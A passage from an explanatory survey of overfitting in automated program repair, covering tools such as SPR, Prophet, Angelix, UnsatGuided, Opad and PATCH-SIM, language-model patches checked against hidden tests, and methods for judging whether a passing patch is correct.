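Neither PushGP nor GPT-4o was clearly better when given 200 examples and no description. PushGP solved more problems, but GPT-4o had a slightly higher average success rate, at about 23% of attempts compared with 18%. Both solved fewer problems when given only 50 examples, though GPT-4o's total did not change if it also had a description.

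Descriptions and examples can each specify behavior that the other leaves open. When the task was to return the middle of a string, GPT-4o succeeded in 9% of attempts from 200 examples and in every attempt from the description. PushGP succeeded in 75%. When the task was to make change with the fewest coins, GPT-4o never succeeded from the description alone, but it succeeded in 76% of attempts with 200 examples added. The program has to return four separate numbers, and the examples probably showed the expected format.

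We can't tell from this experiment which system overfits more, because a failed attempt may have failed the training cases too. PushGP ran thousands of programs on those cases and kept the best, while GPT-4o wrote each program in one attempt without running it. GPT-4o's training data may also have included some of the problems, since most came from public websites. In an earlier study by the same group, GPT-4o did best on problems that often appear online. The group tested a version from August 2024, so its scores are weak evidence of how well 2026 models would do.

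Other systems do use tests to choose among a language model's programs. *Fully Autonomous Programming using Iterative Multi-Agent Debugging with Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that ranks candidates on the suite's training cases. The paper reports results on separate test cases, as in the work on genetic programming.

*SpecFirst* (2026) uses a much larger benchmark, in which an AI agent has to rebuild 200 real command-line programs, including the database SQLite, from scratch. The agent gets the documentation and a copy of the original program that it can run but not read, so it can get the right output for any input it tries instead of relying on a fixed list of examples. Hidden tests, with a median of 770 per program, then check the rebuilt program. On average, these tests run about 80% of the original program's lines, so a rebuilt program could pass them all and still lack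 a feature that only the other 20% provides.

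## Counting correct and incorrect patches among those that pass

A repair tool usually stops at the first patch that passes, so most studies of overfitting evaluate that patch or a few like it. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) let their tools keep searching and counted every patch that passed. Wrong patches usually far outnumbered correct ones, and giving a tool more patches to choose from often made it fix fewer bugs.

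Their two tools, SPR and Prophet, can make the same edits. Both rank the program's statements by how closely they are linked to the failing test, then try a fixed set of changes on each. They can alter the condition of an if statement, put a new condition around a statement, insert a conditional exit, initialize some memory, replace a variable, constant or function with another, or copy a statement from elsewhere and adapt it. To decide which candidates to test first, SPR follows hand-written rules, while Prophet uses a model trained on patches by human developers.

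### Sixteen search spaces for each defect

In the standard version, the tools edit only the 200 highest-ranked statements, and a new condition can only check whether a variable equals a constant. Long and Rinard varied the number of statements considered (100, 200, 300 or 2,000), whether to allow richer conditions (such as x < y), and whether to allow richer replacements (such as x + y in place of x). This gave 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 search spaces for each of the 69 defects that remain in GenProg's benchmark after excluding the 36 deliberate changes.

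For 45 of the defects, none of the spaces contained a correct patch. For the other 24, the researchers ran both tools for up to 12 hours on every space and recorded each patch that passed. No defect had more than four correct patches in any space.

In the standard search space, Prophet found 2,564 passing patches for the 11 defects outside PHP. Seven of these patches were correct, or about one for every 365 incorrect patches. One libtiff defect contributed 1,703 of the patches, so the total overstates how many a typical defect had. Among the nine defects with any passing patch, the median was 58 passing patches per defect.

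Prophet found 285 passing patches for the 13 PHP defects. Of these, 18 were correct, or about 15 wrong patches for each correct one. Five of the defects had exactly one passing patch, and it was correct. Long and Rinard credit PHP's test suite, which has 8,471 tests, more than ten times as many as any other program in the benchmark.

The pattern also appears in Java. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* cites a collection of 1,988 passing patches from the tool PraPR. Researchers labeled 83 of them correct.

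### Why a larger space can yield fewer correct repairs

The table covers only defects with a correct patch somewhere in the space, and compares the standard space with the largest one.

| Tool | Space | Defects with a correct patch in the space | Correct patch passed first | Wrong patch passed first | Nothing passed in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Standard | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| SPR | Largest | 24 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
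| Prophet | Standard | 19 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Prophet | Largest | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

The largest space contained correct patches for five more defects, but Prophet returned correct patches for nine fewer defects. In some cases it ran out of time, and in others a wrong patch passed the tests before Prophet tried the correct one.

Wrong patches can keep a correct patch from coming first even when the search has enough time. When Long and Rinard kept the standard 200 statements and allowed richer conditions, Prophet still found a passing patch for all 19 defects, but the number whose first passing patch was correct fell from 15 to 11.

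A defect in GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, shows both problems. The table gives SPR's results as the number of statements grows. It counts each template as one candidate, because a template with a blank condition can produce several patches.

| Statements considered | Templates in the space | Position of the first correct template | Passing patches found | Correct patches found | First patch to pass |
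|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29,703 | none | 0 | 0 | none |
| 200 | 50,672 | 14,645 | 3 | 2 | correct |
| 300 | 69,661 | 20,779 | 15 | 2 | wrong |
| 2,000 | 389,124 | 148,326 | 5 | 0 | wrong |

The correct repair replaces a value in an existing statement, and SPR tries changes to conditions before it tries replacements. With 200 statements, no changed condition passed the tests, so SPR reached the correct repair. With 300, five wrong patches that changed conditions passed first. With 2,000, SPR tested about 78,000 templates in 12 hours and never reached the correct one.

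If SPR had tested the passing patches in random order, the chance of a correct one coming first would have been 2/3 with 200 statements and 2/15 with 300, because the extra 100 statements added only incorrect patches.

### How much code can change without failing a test

To pass the test suite, a wrong patch has to make the failing test pass without breaking the tests that already passed. Random changes often meet the second requirement. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, made random changes to 22 programs, each time copying, deleting or swapping a piece of code. On average, 36.8% of the changed programs still compiled and passed every test, or 33.9% when counting only changes to source code.

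These figures cover only code that at least one test runs. The researchers left out untested code because almost any change to it would pass. A repair tool often changes code that the failing test runs but few other tests do, like the POST code in nullhttpd, so the other tests can detect little of what a patch does there.

Schulte and colleagues call a change neutral if the program still passes its tests. A neutral change may have no effect on the output, may change it harmlessly, or may break something the tests don't check. The percentage of neutral changes includes all three cases, so it is not an estimate of how many changes are harmless.

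The researchers read 35 neutral variants of one program, a bubble sort, and found that all 35 still sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing, ten changed internal values that didn't matter, and most of the others did redundant work. But this program has only 34 lines, and its ten tests run every statement, so we can't infer much from it about a web server with six tests.

They also tried a weaker test of the bubble sort, which checked only that it compiled and ran without crashing. Under this test, 84.8% of the changes were neutral, compared with about a quarter under the proper tests. Most of the additional neutral variants presumably no longer sorted.

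Neutral variants can also fix bugs that the existing tests miss. The researchers planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and made 5,000 neutral variants of each program without using any test that exposed the bugs. For 12 of the 55 bugs, at least one variant passed the hidden test for that bug. The existing tests accepted random changes that happened to fix a bug, and they can also accept changes that introduce one.

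Some of this freedom remains even with very thorough tests. Four of the programs had between 1,608 and 13,494 tests each, and 21% to 38% of changes to their source code were still neutral. Many of these changes may produce other correct versions of the program. If so, adding tests until every change fails would be a mistake, because the tests would reject correct programs too.

### Finding conditions in stages

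If many wrong patches pass, a tool needs another basis for choosing the correct one, and it must search efficiently enough to reach it. SPR mainly improved the efficiency of the search. Long and Rinard's *Staged Program Repair with Condition Synthesis* illustrates this with a bug in PHP's DatePeriod constructor, which accepts either several arguments or a single string. The code used the string's length to tell the two forms apart. When a program passed an empty value, the length was zero, so PHP took the wrong branch and crashed.

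SPR repaired it as follows:

1. It changed the condition from "the length is not zero" to "the length is not zero, or [blank]". At first the blank was always false, so nothing changed.
2. It ran the failing test with different true and false values in the blank, trying up to 11 sequences. Making the last value true produced the correct output. If no sequence had worked, SPR would have dropped the template.
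3. It reran the tests and recorded the program's variables each time it reached the blank. In the 6,974 tests that already passed, the blank had to stay false.
4. It looked for a simple comparison that matched the recorded values, and found "the string pointer is not zero".
5. It put this condition in the blank and ran the full suite, which passed.

The result is equivalent to the PHP developers' fix. SPR tried 64 templates with a blank condition on this bug, and only one passed step 2. Across the benchmark, more than 99% of such templates failed at that step, so SPR never had to construct conditions for them.

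SPR produced a passing patch for 38 of the 69 defects, compared with 16 for GenProg and 25 for AE. It produced a correct patch for 11, compared with one for GenProg and two for AE. Despite this large improvement, 27 of SPR's 38 first passing patches were wrong. Its staged search quickly finds conditions that fit the tests, but many incorrect conditions also fit them.

Some of SPR's conditions special-case the tests. *Angelix* (Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury) gives the example of a repair that adds "or the length of the regular expression is 42". SPR takes its constants from values it observes during the tests, so it can easily build a condition that matches one test input.

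### Learning which patches look human

Prophet deals more directly with how to choose among passing patches. It starts with a collection of correct patches written by human developers and describes each by a list of features, which record what the patch changes, what kind of code surrounds it, and how the program uses the same variables elsewhere. A feature might record that a new condition checks a variable that the next statement uses.

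Prophet then gives every candidate patch a probability proportional to

exp(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …)

where each f is a feature and each w is its weight. Training chooses the weights that make the human patches as probable as possible. Prophet tests the candidates from most to least probable, and the tests still decide which ones pass.

In the standard search space, the first patch to pass the tests was correct for 11 defects with SPR and 15 with Prophet. Both systems search the same patches with the same tests, so the gain must come from the order in which they try the patches.

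Long and Rinard also estimated how much Prophet's order would help a developer who reads up to ten passing patches per defect. The developer would find a correct patch for 16 defects with Prophet's order, compared with about 12.5 on average if the same patches were in random order. The gain was larger outside PHP, where the tests were weaker and Prophet's order raised the number from about two defects to five.

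But Prophet's lead over SPR disappeared when Long and Rinard allowed richer conditions. Each tool's first patch was then correct for 11 defects. For the DatePeriod bug, Prophet found 38 passing patches with the richer conditions, up from two, and the correct one came eleventh. A general model of human patches may not be enough to choose among dozens of similar conditions.

### Forbidding some edits and keeping others small

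In 2016, Shin Hwei Tan and colleagues proposed forbidding certain kinds of edit, such as deleting a control statement or inserting an early exit. A repair tool that follows these rules rejects any patch containing such an edit, even if the patch passes every test. This would rule out many of the deletions that Qi and colleagues found, but it can also rule out correct repairs, such as deleting the if statement to fix the Python defect.

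Another approach is to prefer patches that change little. DirectFix and its successor Angelix, which the IntroClass experiments tested, both use a constraint solver to find a patch that passes the tests while keeping as many parts of the original expressions as possible.

DirectFix translates the meaning of the whole program into constraints, which becomes impractical for large programs. Angelix records only which values of the suspicious expressions make each test pass and what the nearby variables contain at that moment. The size of this record doesn't depend on the size of the program, so Angelix can handle programs with millions of lines and still change several expressions at once.

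Mechtaev and colleagues compare Angelix with SPR on the libtiff defect that had 1,703 passing patches under Prophet. Part of the faulty condition required an image to have more than one strip. Angelix changed the 1 to a 2, exactly as the developers had. SPR added "and not true", which made the condition always false, so the code it controlled never ran. One of Kali's edits has the same effect. SPR's search space did contain a correct patch. When Long and Rinard let SPR continue, it found 2,003 passing patches, and the correct one was third.

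| Result on five programs | Angelix | SPR |
|---|---|---|
| Defects with a passing patch | 28 | 31 |
| Patches that deleted functionality | 6 (21%) | 13 (42%) |
| Patches equivalent to the developers' fix | 10 (36%) | 11 (35%) |

Angelix deleted functionality half as often, but its share of patches equivalent to the developers' fix was almost the same. Preferring small changes therefore seems to have replaced some crude wrong patches with subtler wrong ones. A subtler patch may still help a programmer more. In the libtiff case, Angelix changed the exact number that was wrong, while SPR only identified the right if statement.

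With suitable tests, a small change can be very accurate. Mechtaev and colleagues ran Angelix on Heartbleed, a bug that let attackers read private data from servers using the OpenSSL encryption library. The server did not check the length given in a request for its contents, called the payload. Angelix added the check "payload + 18 < record length". The developers' fix rejects a request when 1 + 2 + payload + 16 exceeds the record length. For whole numbers, both set the same limit. But the researchers had added four tests for missing corner cases before running the tool, so the result does not show how Angelix would have done with the original tests.

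### Proposing fewer patches with better evidence

ACS, a Java tool, also repairs programs by adding or changing conditions, but it uses several sources of evidence about which condition a programmer would write. According to *Precise Condition Synthesis for Program Repair* (2016), these are the places where the program uses each variable, the program's documentation, and common conditions in the source code of existing projects.

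This evidence lets ACS use a method that looks like special-casing. If a failing test expects a certain answer, ACS can add a condition and return that answer directly. If a function crashes on an empty list when it should return 0, "if the list is empty, return 0" is a good repair. A patch such as "if the list is 3, 8, 5, return 16" is useless for any other list. Both patches pass their tests, so the method is safe only if ACS can tell a boundary case from an arbitrary input.

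ACS produced 23 patches for bugs in four Defects4J projects, and 17 of them (73.9%) were correct, a much higher share than Nopol achieved in the study by Martinez and colleagues. But ACS generates patches conservatively, so it fixed only 7.6% of the bugs. This may suit someone who wants to install patches without much review, since for most bugs ACS returns no patch instead of a wrong one.

### Many samples from a language model

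A language model takes Prophet's idea further by writing the patch itself, after training on a huge amount of human code, whereas Prophet can only rank the patches its templates produce. The model can also read a description of the bug. Edits such as "and not true" don't look like ordinary code, so a model should rarely propose them, though a patch that looks like human code can still be wrong.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an experiment on 449 tasks from real projects. It ran generated tests on each model's patches, then ran hidden tests on those that passed. Of the first patches that passed the generated tests, 50 of 229 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (22%) and 58 of 176 by GPT-4o (33%) failed the hidden tests. By comparison, 71% of SPR's first patches were wrong, but SPR was run on different bugs, and hidden tests miss some faults that a careful reader would find. Both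 models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

The models then revised their patches using the test results, and each ended up with 22 more passing patches. Among passing patches, the number that failed the hidden tests rose by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o, while the number that also passed the hidden tests rose by 8 and 9. The failure rates among passing patches rose to 25.5% for Claude and 35.9% for GPT-4o.

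Drawing many samples for each bug could have a similar effect. Suppose a model is used on 50 easy bugs and 50 hard ones. On an easy bug, each sample has a 30% chance of being correct and a 5% chance of being wrong but passing the tests. On a hard bug, the chances are 0.1% and 2%. The samples are independent, and the tool returns the first one that passes.

| Expected result | One sample per bug | Up to 100 samples per bug |
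|---|---|---|
| Bugs with a passing patch | 19 | 94 |
| Bugs with a correct patch | 15 | 45 |
| Share of returned patches that are correct | 81% | 48% |

With more sampling, the model fixes three times as many bugs, but about half of its patches are now wrong. The share of correct patches falls because the tool now returns patches for hard bugs, where a sample is 20 times as likely to be a wrong patch that passes as a correct one. More sampling does not make the first passing patch for any particular bug less reliable. A user who sees only the number of passing patches would think the tool had improved about fivefold.

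A repair tool can safely use a large pool of sampled patches only if its tests reject every wrong patch or a filter removes the wrong ones afterward. SWEPatchTest, a benchmark also described in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, measures how well generated tests reject wrong patches. It has 619 tasks and 82,579 patches, not counting the reference fixes. With the best setup, the generated tests failed on the buggy program and passed on the reference fix for 59% of tasks. They also accepted every sampled patch labeled correct and rejected every one labeled wrong for only 9% of tasks. The labels come from each task's official tests, so even a perfect score would not reveal mistakes in those tests.

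## Adding tests while the repair search runs

Extra tests can reject wrong patches, but people who use a repair tool mainly want correct ones. Whether extra tests help the tool find correct patches depends on how it uses them.

After a search finishes, researchers can run more tests on its patches and discard the ones that fail. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that this filtering can only shrink the set of accepted patches or leave it unchanged, because any patch that passes the larger suite also passes the smaller one. Filtering cannot add a correct patch that the search did not find.

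Using the extra tests during the search can change which patch the tool returns. If a wrong patch passes the original tests but fails an extra one, the search continues and can find a correct patch.

But extra tests take time to run, so the search tries fewer candidates and may hit its time limit too early. A test with a wrong expected output can also reject the correct patch. If the tool can't build a correct patch, better tests leave it with no patch, which probably explains the GenProg reruns that produced none.

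### Generated inputs still need answers

A test generator can produce thousands of inputs, but it doesn't know what the program should do with them. Motwani and colleagues took the expected answers from the developers' fixed version, which doesn't exist yet when someone is repairing a new bug. (A language model can guess the answers from a description of the bug, though it may misread the description in the same way when it writes the patch.)

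Another option is to use the buggy program's current output as the expected result in new tests. Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2017), in *Test Case Generation for Program Repair*, show the danger with a faulty addition function that subtracts whenever the first number is 10. For the inputs 5 and 5 it returns 10, so the generated test is correct. For 10 and 8 it returns 2, so the generated test requires 10 + 8 to equal 2, and any correct patch fails it.

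A tool therefore can't reject every patch that fails a generated test. Yu and colleagues proposed MinImpact for the Java version of GenProg. It collects all the patches that pass the human-written tests and returns the one that fails the fewest generated tests. They tried MinImpact and UnsatGuided, a method for Nopol, on 224 bugs from Defects4J. The generated tests often changed which patch a tool returned, but had little effect on whether the patch was correct.

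### Dropping tests that contradict the others

Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, studied UnsatGuided in more detail. It works as follows:

1. Nopol builds a patch from the human-written tests.
2. The generator EvoSuite writes tests for the files that the patch changes, with expected answers copied from the buggy program.
3. UnsatGuided adds one generated test to the suite and runs Nopol again, allowing twice as long as the first patch took.
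4. If Nopol finds a patch, the test stays. Otherwise, UnsatGuided drops it.
5. After trying every generated test this way, UnsatGuided returns the latest patch.

The idea is that a wrong answer will often contradict the human-written tests, so no patch Nopol can build will satisfy both. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a function f that should add 1 to x when x is between 1 and 7 and subtract 1 otherwise. The buggy version adds 1 only up to 4, so it is wrong for 5, 6 and 7. In this example, the repair tool can only write conditions that select one unbroken range of numbers.

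| Human-written tests | Possible first patch | Generated test | Is its answer right? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(0) = −1, f(1) = 2, f(7) = 8, f(10) = 9 | Add 1 if 0 < x < 10 | f(5) = 4 | no | Dropped |
| f(0) = −1, f(1) = 2, f(7) = 8, f(10) = 9 | Add 1 if 0 < x < 10 | f(8) = 7 | yes | Kept, and the condition becomes 0 < x < 8, which is correct |
| f(0) = −1, f(1) = 2, f(6) = 7, f(8) = 7 | Add 1 if 0 < x < 7 | f(7) = 6 | no | Kept, and the correct condition now fails |

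In the top row, the human-written tests require the function to add 1 at both 1 and 7. Any unbroken range that includes both also includes 5, so f(5) = 4 creates a contradiction. In the bottom row, no human-written test covers 7, so the wrong answer creates no contradiction and forces the repair to keep part of the bug. UnsatGuided can therefore detect a wrong answer only where the human-written tests already imply the right one.

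### Fewer regressions, but few new correct patches

Nopol patched 42 of the 224 bugs. Yu and colleagues corrected the generated tests by running them on the developers' fixed version, then counted how many of these tests each bug's patch failed before and after UnsatGuided was applied. They counted regressions, where a patch breaks something that used to work, separately from incomplete fixes, where it leaves part of the bug in place. Six of the original patches had both faults.

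| Fault in the original patch | Patches with the fault | Reduced | Unchanged | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 19 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Incomplete fix | 13 | 2 | 9 | 2 |

UnsatGuided also introduced a regression into one patch that had none. Still, it clearly helped with regressions, and for six bugs it removed all those that the tests could detect. This makes sense because the added tests copy their expected answers from the buggy program, and those answers are right wherever the program already works. The copied answers are wrong for the inputs that the bug affects.

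EvoSuite produced about 70,600 tests for the 42 bugs, and only 260 had wrong answers. UnsatGuided dropped 20 of these, along with about 920 tests whose answers were right. It dropped so many good tests because Nopol can fail to find a patch for reasons other than a contradiction, such as running out of time or being unable to build a condition that fits.

For four bugs, UnsatGuided dropped every generated test whose expected output was wrong. Nopol's original patches for these bugs already gave the right outputs on those tests' inputs, so the human-written tests were presumably strong enough to contradict the wrong ones.

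Two of the original patches were correct, and UnsatGuided left both correct. It also turned one wrong patch into a correct one. The bug was in a Commons Math method that threw an exception when the product of two numbers was zero or more, instead of only when it was above zero. Nopol's original patch also required the product to be negative, so the method never threw the exception. With the generated tests, Nopol instead required the product not to be zero, which is equivalent to the developers' fix.

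This raises the number of correct patches from two to three out of 42. The researchers read only one randomly chosen new patch per bug, so they could have missed other correct ones. But the generated tests failed to expose 14 original patches that proved wrong when read, so the table above probably understates how many faults remained.

The tests did expose faults in three of the five Nopol patches that Martinez and colleagues had judged correct by hand, and a second reading confirmed that all three were wrong.

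Nopol took at most 17 minutes to find each of its original patches. With UnsatGuided, the average run took an hour or less for 28 of the bugs, but more than ten hours for three and about 24 hours for the slowest. That is a lot of extra time for one additional correct patch, though it may be worthwhile to avoid regressions in software that already works.

### Checking only for crashes and memory errors

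Whatever a program is supposed to do, it shouldn't crash or read memory that it has already released, so a tool can check for these faults without knowing the right output. *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues, 2017) introduces a filter called Opad based on this principle.

Opad generates tests by fuzzing, which randomly changes existing inputs and keeps the variants that make the program execute new paths. It runs the buggy and patched programs on the same tests and rejects a patch if the patched program crashes on any test where the buggy one doesn't, or if it has additional memory errors or leaks. Opad also checks for memory faults when running the developers' tests.

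Opad compares the patched program with the buggy one because large C programs contain many unrelated bugs, which a correct patch isn't supposed to fix. For 53% of the bugs in the study, the correct patch failed some tests that the buggy program also failed, so a rule that rejected every failing patch would have rejected these correct ones.

Yang and colleagues applied Opad to patches from GenProg, AE, Kali and SPR for 45 bugs in GenProg's benchmark. It rejected 321 of the 427 overfitted patches, or 75%. But one libtiff bug accounted for 248 of the rejected patches, 238 of them from SPR. Opad rejected 73 of the 179 overfitted patches for the other bugs, or 41%.

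Opad did especially poorly on the web server lighttpd, where it rejected only two of 41 overfitted patches. A server can return the wrong page or ignore a setting without crashing. The GenProg patch that removed POST from nullhttpd would probably pass Opad's checks too.

The researchers think better oracles would make the generated tests much more useful. For one bug, they judged 2,310 of the 5,967 generated tests relevant, but checking for crashes and memory errors made little use of them.

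### From rejected patches to repaired bugs

A filter can also change the result of a search if the search continues after each rejection. Yang and colleagues tested this by connecting the Opad filter to SPR for 19 bugs that had a correct patch in SPR's search space. They did not try this with GenProg or Kali because those tools had no further correct patches to find.

SPR gained one correct repair, for the libtiff bug that it had originally patched by adding "and not true" to a condition. That patch disabled a whole branch, which the program needs to handle malformed images. Fuzzing produced malformed images that crashed the patched program, so Opad rejected the patch. SPR reached the correct patch after Opad had rejected 13 wrong ones.

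SPR correctly repaired 12 bugs instead of 11 when Opad checked the generated tests only for crashes. With memory checks also turned on, Opad rejected the correct patches for two PHP bugs that SPR had previously repaired. The detailed results therefore show ten correct repairs with the full version of Opad, one fewer than SPR achieved alone.

Opad also rejected the correct patch for the libtiff bug that had 248 overfitted patches. The buggy program had always stopped before reaching an outdated check elsewhere in the code. The correct patch let it continue to that check, which stopped it with an error. The researchers reported this second bug to libtiff's developers, who fixed it. Finding it was useful to programmers, but rejecting the correct patch left SPR with no way to repair the original bug, even though Opad had also rejected hundreds of wrong patches.

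### Larger suites with correct answers

Zemín and colleagues gave repair tools larger test suites for the student programs. They took the expected answers from correct reference programs, so none were missing. Each tool had up to two hours per program. The table counts student programs.

| Tool | Extra tests per assignment | Patched | Patched correctly | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelix | none | 89 | 23 | 5 |
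| Angelix | about 100 | 36 | 33 | 47 |
| Angelix | about 1,000 | 20 | 16 | 69 |
| Nopol | none | 32 | 6 | 0 |
| Nopol | about 100 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Nopol | about 1,000 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| GenProg | none | 127 | 30 | 2 |
| GenProg | about 100 | 256 | 10 | 135 |
| GenProg | about 1,000 | 193 | 11 | 237 |

Angelix's results are the best evidence in these studies that extra tests can help a search find correct patches. With about 100 extra tests, Angelix correctly repaired ten more programs, five that reverse the digits of a number and five that find a median. The share of its patches that were correct rose from 26% to 92%.

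Angelix correctly repaired 17 fewer programs with about 1,000 extra tests than with 100. The drop is probably due to lack of time, because Angelix has to analyze how the program behaves on the tests it reasons about, and it reached its time limit on 22 more programs. The larger suite can't have ruled out the correct patches Angelix had found with 100 extra tests, since a correct patch passes any test whose expected output is right. A longer time limit might recover some of the lost repairs.

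Nopol never ran out of time, because it discards tests that it classifies as redundant. For Nopol, the extra tests did little more than remove wrong patches, without adding correct ones. GenProg also lost many correct repairs, but its implausible patch counts make this weak evidence about the effect of more tests.

Few real projects have a correct reference program to supply the expected outputs for new tests. Even so, the results suggest that a tool should choose its extra tests carefully, since a hundred good tests can be more useful than a thousand if the search has to finish in two hours.

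### Evolving tests and programs together

One way to choose tests is to look for inputs that the current programs get wrong. Coevolution does this by evolving two populations, one of programs and one of tests. In the simplest version, a program scores a point for every test it passes, and a test scores a point for every program that fails it. The invented example below uses three programs that try to find the median of three numbers.

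| Input | Median | Returns the first number | Returns the second number | Student's program from the IntroClass example | Test's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | fails | passes | passes | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | passes | fails | passes | 1 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 1 | fails | fails | fails | 3 |
| **Program's score** | | 1 | 1 | 2 | |

The student's program has the highest score, so it is the most likely to have descendants. The input 2, 0, 1 has the highest score among the tests, so the search generates more inputs like it. A variant of the student's program that handles this input then has an advantage. As the programs improve, the easy tests no longer score points and the search shifts to harder ones.

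Andrea Arcuri and Xin Yao applied coevolution to bug fixing in 2008, a year before GenProg appeared. Their system took a buggy program and a formal specification and, according to Zemín and colleagues, computed its tests automatically from both. It checked each output against the specification, so nobody had to write expected outputs. In preliminary experiments, the system fixed bugs in a sorting program. In 2012, Josh Wilkerson, Daniel Tauritz and James Bridges reported that a later coevolutionary system had corrected five bugs planted in two larger programs. These results show that the method can work, but they cover too few bugs to show how often it avoids overfitting.

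Coevolution depends heavily on its oracle. If the tests copied their answers from the buggy program, a test with a wrong answer would fail every correct program. That test would score highly, and the search would produce more like it. A specification can also be incomplete. If it required only that a sorting program's output be in order, no input could expose a program that always returns an empty list.

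*Program Repair by Fuzzing over Patch and Input Space* (2023) describes a version that needs no specification. One fuzzer generates patches and adds those that pass the current tests to a shared pool. A second fuzzer generates inputs and removes any patch that crashes on one of them. Each input that exposes a bad patch joins the test suite, so later patches have to handle it. But the new tests check only for crashes, so the second fuzzer can't detect a patch that removes a feature without causing a crash.

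## Tools that predict whether a passing patch is correct

When nobody can supply correct answers for new tests, a repair system needs other evidence to tell correct patches from overfitted ones. Researchers call this task patch correctness assessment. Opad does it by looking for new crashes and memory errors, but most such tools try to catch a wider range of faults.

Some tools that predict whether a passing patch is correct compare it with the developers' fix, so they are useful for scoring repair systems in an experiment but not for repairing a new bug.

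### Tools that need the developers' fix

DiffTGen searches for an input on which the patched program and a reference version behave differently. An oracle, usually a person, then decides whether the difference is a fault. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, DiffTGen found tests that exposed faults in 39 of 79 possibly incorrect patches and left the other 40 undecided.

Random testing against a reference takes its expected results from the developers' fixed program, as Motwani and colleagues did. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) applied this method to 638 patches from 14 repair systems. Random testing exposed 274 of the 381 patches that earlier researchers had labeled overfitted (72%), while DiffTGen exposed 143 (38%). The two procedures gave their test generators different amounts of time and used different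 methods to record differences in behavior, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the design mattered.

The same study's tests exposed ten patches that had been mislabeled "correct" and raised six false alarms. Some false alarms came from inputs the program was never meant to accept, and others from quirks in the developers' fix. In their QuixBugs study, Ye and colleagues discarded any input that made the reference program throw an exception. If a patch passed all the generated tests, they recorded the result as "unknown", not "correct".

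### PATCH-SIM: comparing runs before and after a patch

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, proposed a tool that doesn't need the developers' fix. It is usually known as PATCH-SIM, after the first of its two assumptions:

- **PATCH-SIM:** after a correct patch, tests that already passed should run much as before, while failing tests should run differently.
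- **TEST-SIM:** two tests that run in similar ways probably have the same result.

The second assumption lets the tool use generated inputs even though nobody knows the right outputs for them. It works as follows:

1. The test generator Randoop writes inputs that run the patched method, and the tool selects up to 20 of them.
2. The tool runs each new input on the buggy program and records the sequence of statements executed. It labels the input "passing" or "failing" according to which original test ran most similarly.
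3. It runs the original and new tests on both the buggy and patched programs and measures how much each sequence changed.
4. It rejects the patch if any passing test changed by 0.25 or more, or if the largest change in a passing test was at least as big as the average change in the failing tests.

The distance between two sequences is

1 − (length of their longest common subsequence) ÷ (length of the longer sequence)

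Suppose a passing test executed statements 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 before the patch and 1, 2, 5 afterward. The longest common subsequence is 1, 2, 5, so the distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, and the tool rejects the patch.

For example, drawing a pie chart with no dataset caused an exception in a Java charting library. jKali's patch made the drawing method return immediately. The tests checked only that drawing threw no exception, so a method that drew nothing passed them. But a test that had executed the drawing code before the patch now skipped all of it, which is a large change for a passing test.

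Generated inputs help when the original tests are too similar. Nopol patched a crash in a text-replacement method by skipping the main loop whenever a setting called "repeat" was off. That setting was on in every passing test and off in every failing one, so the passing tests ran almost exactly as before. A new input with "repeat" off that didn't crash the original program would reveal the problem, because the patched program would skip a loop that the original completes.

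Xiong and colleagues tried the tool on 139 patches from five repair systems. It rejected 62 of the 110 incorrect patches (56%) and kept all 29 correct ones. With only the original tests, it rejected 54 incorrect patches, so the generated inputs added only eight. For 21 of the incorrect patches it missed, the only original test that ran the patched method was a failing one, so the tool had no known normal run for comparison.

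The tool rejected 16 of 194 developer patches (8.2%). In ten of these, the passing tests behaved almost the same but executed different statements, for example because the developers had called another method that did the same job. If every correct patch had an 8.2% chance of rejection, the tool would still accept all the patches in a sample of 29 about 8% of the time. Its lack of rejections among correct generated patches is therefore weak evidence that it rarely rejects correct patches in general.

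### Static tools: patterns, similarity and naturalness

Static tools examine the text of a patch without running it, which makes them much faster than dynamic tools. The simplest check for suspicious edits, such as the forbidden edits, or anti-patterns, that Tan and colleagues proposed. On the same 139 patches, these anti-patterns rejected 27 incorrect patches and one correct one. PATCH-SIM had missed 14 of the 27, so using both would have removed 76 of the 110 incorrect patches, along with one correct patch.

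Other static tools are based on the assumption that a correct patch stays close to the original code. One measure counts the nodes that a patch adds to or removes from the program's syntax tree. Changing `a > b + 1` to `c < d + 1` removes three nodes (`a`, `>`, `b`) and adds three, for a distance of 6. Xiong and colleagues found that this measure worked poorly as a filter, because rejecting as many incorrect patches as PATCH-SIM did would have meant rejecting two thirds of the correct ones.

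Part of the problem is that patches with identical behavior can have very different distances. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Attention*, give the example of a patch that replaces the condition of an if statement with "false", so the code inside never runs. Its distance from the original is 6, while deleting the whole block has the same effect but gives a distance of 51.

A newer static method measures "naturalness", meaning how predictable a language model finds the code. If the model gives each token (a word or symbol) a probability p, the score is

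−(log p₁ + log p₂ + …)

Lower scores are better. Like Prophet's ranking, the score favors patches that resemble code people write. It also favors short patches, because each extra token adds to the score.

### Classifiers trained on labeled patches

Learned tools are models trained on patches that people have labeled correct or overfitted, to predict the label. One classifier, developed by Haoye Tian and colleagues, uses the language model BERT to turn the buggy code and the patched code into lists of numbers. A simpler statistical model then learns which combinations of numbers tend to go with correct patches.

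ODS, another learned tool, uses 202 hand-designed features, such as whether a changed variable is local and whether the patch moves code. It combines many decision trees, each of which checks a series of these features.

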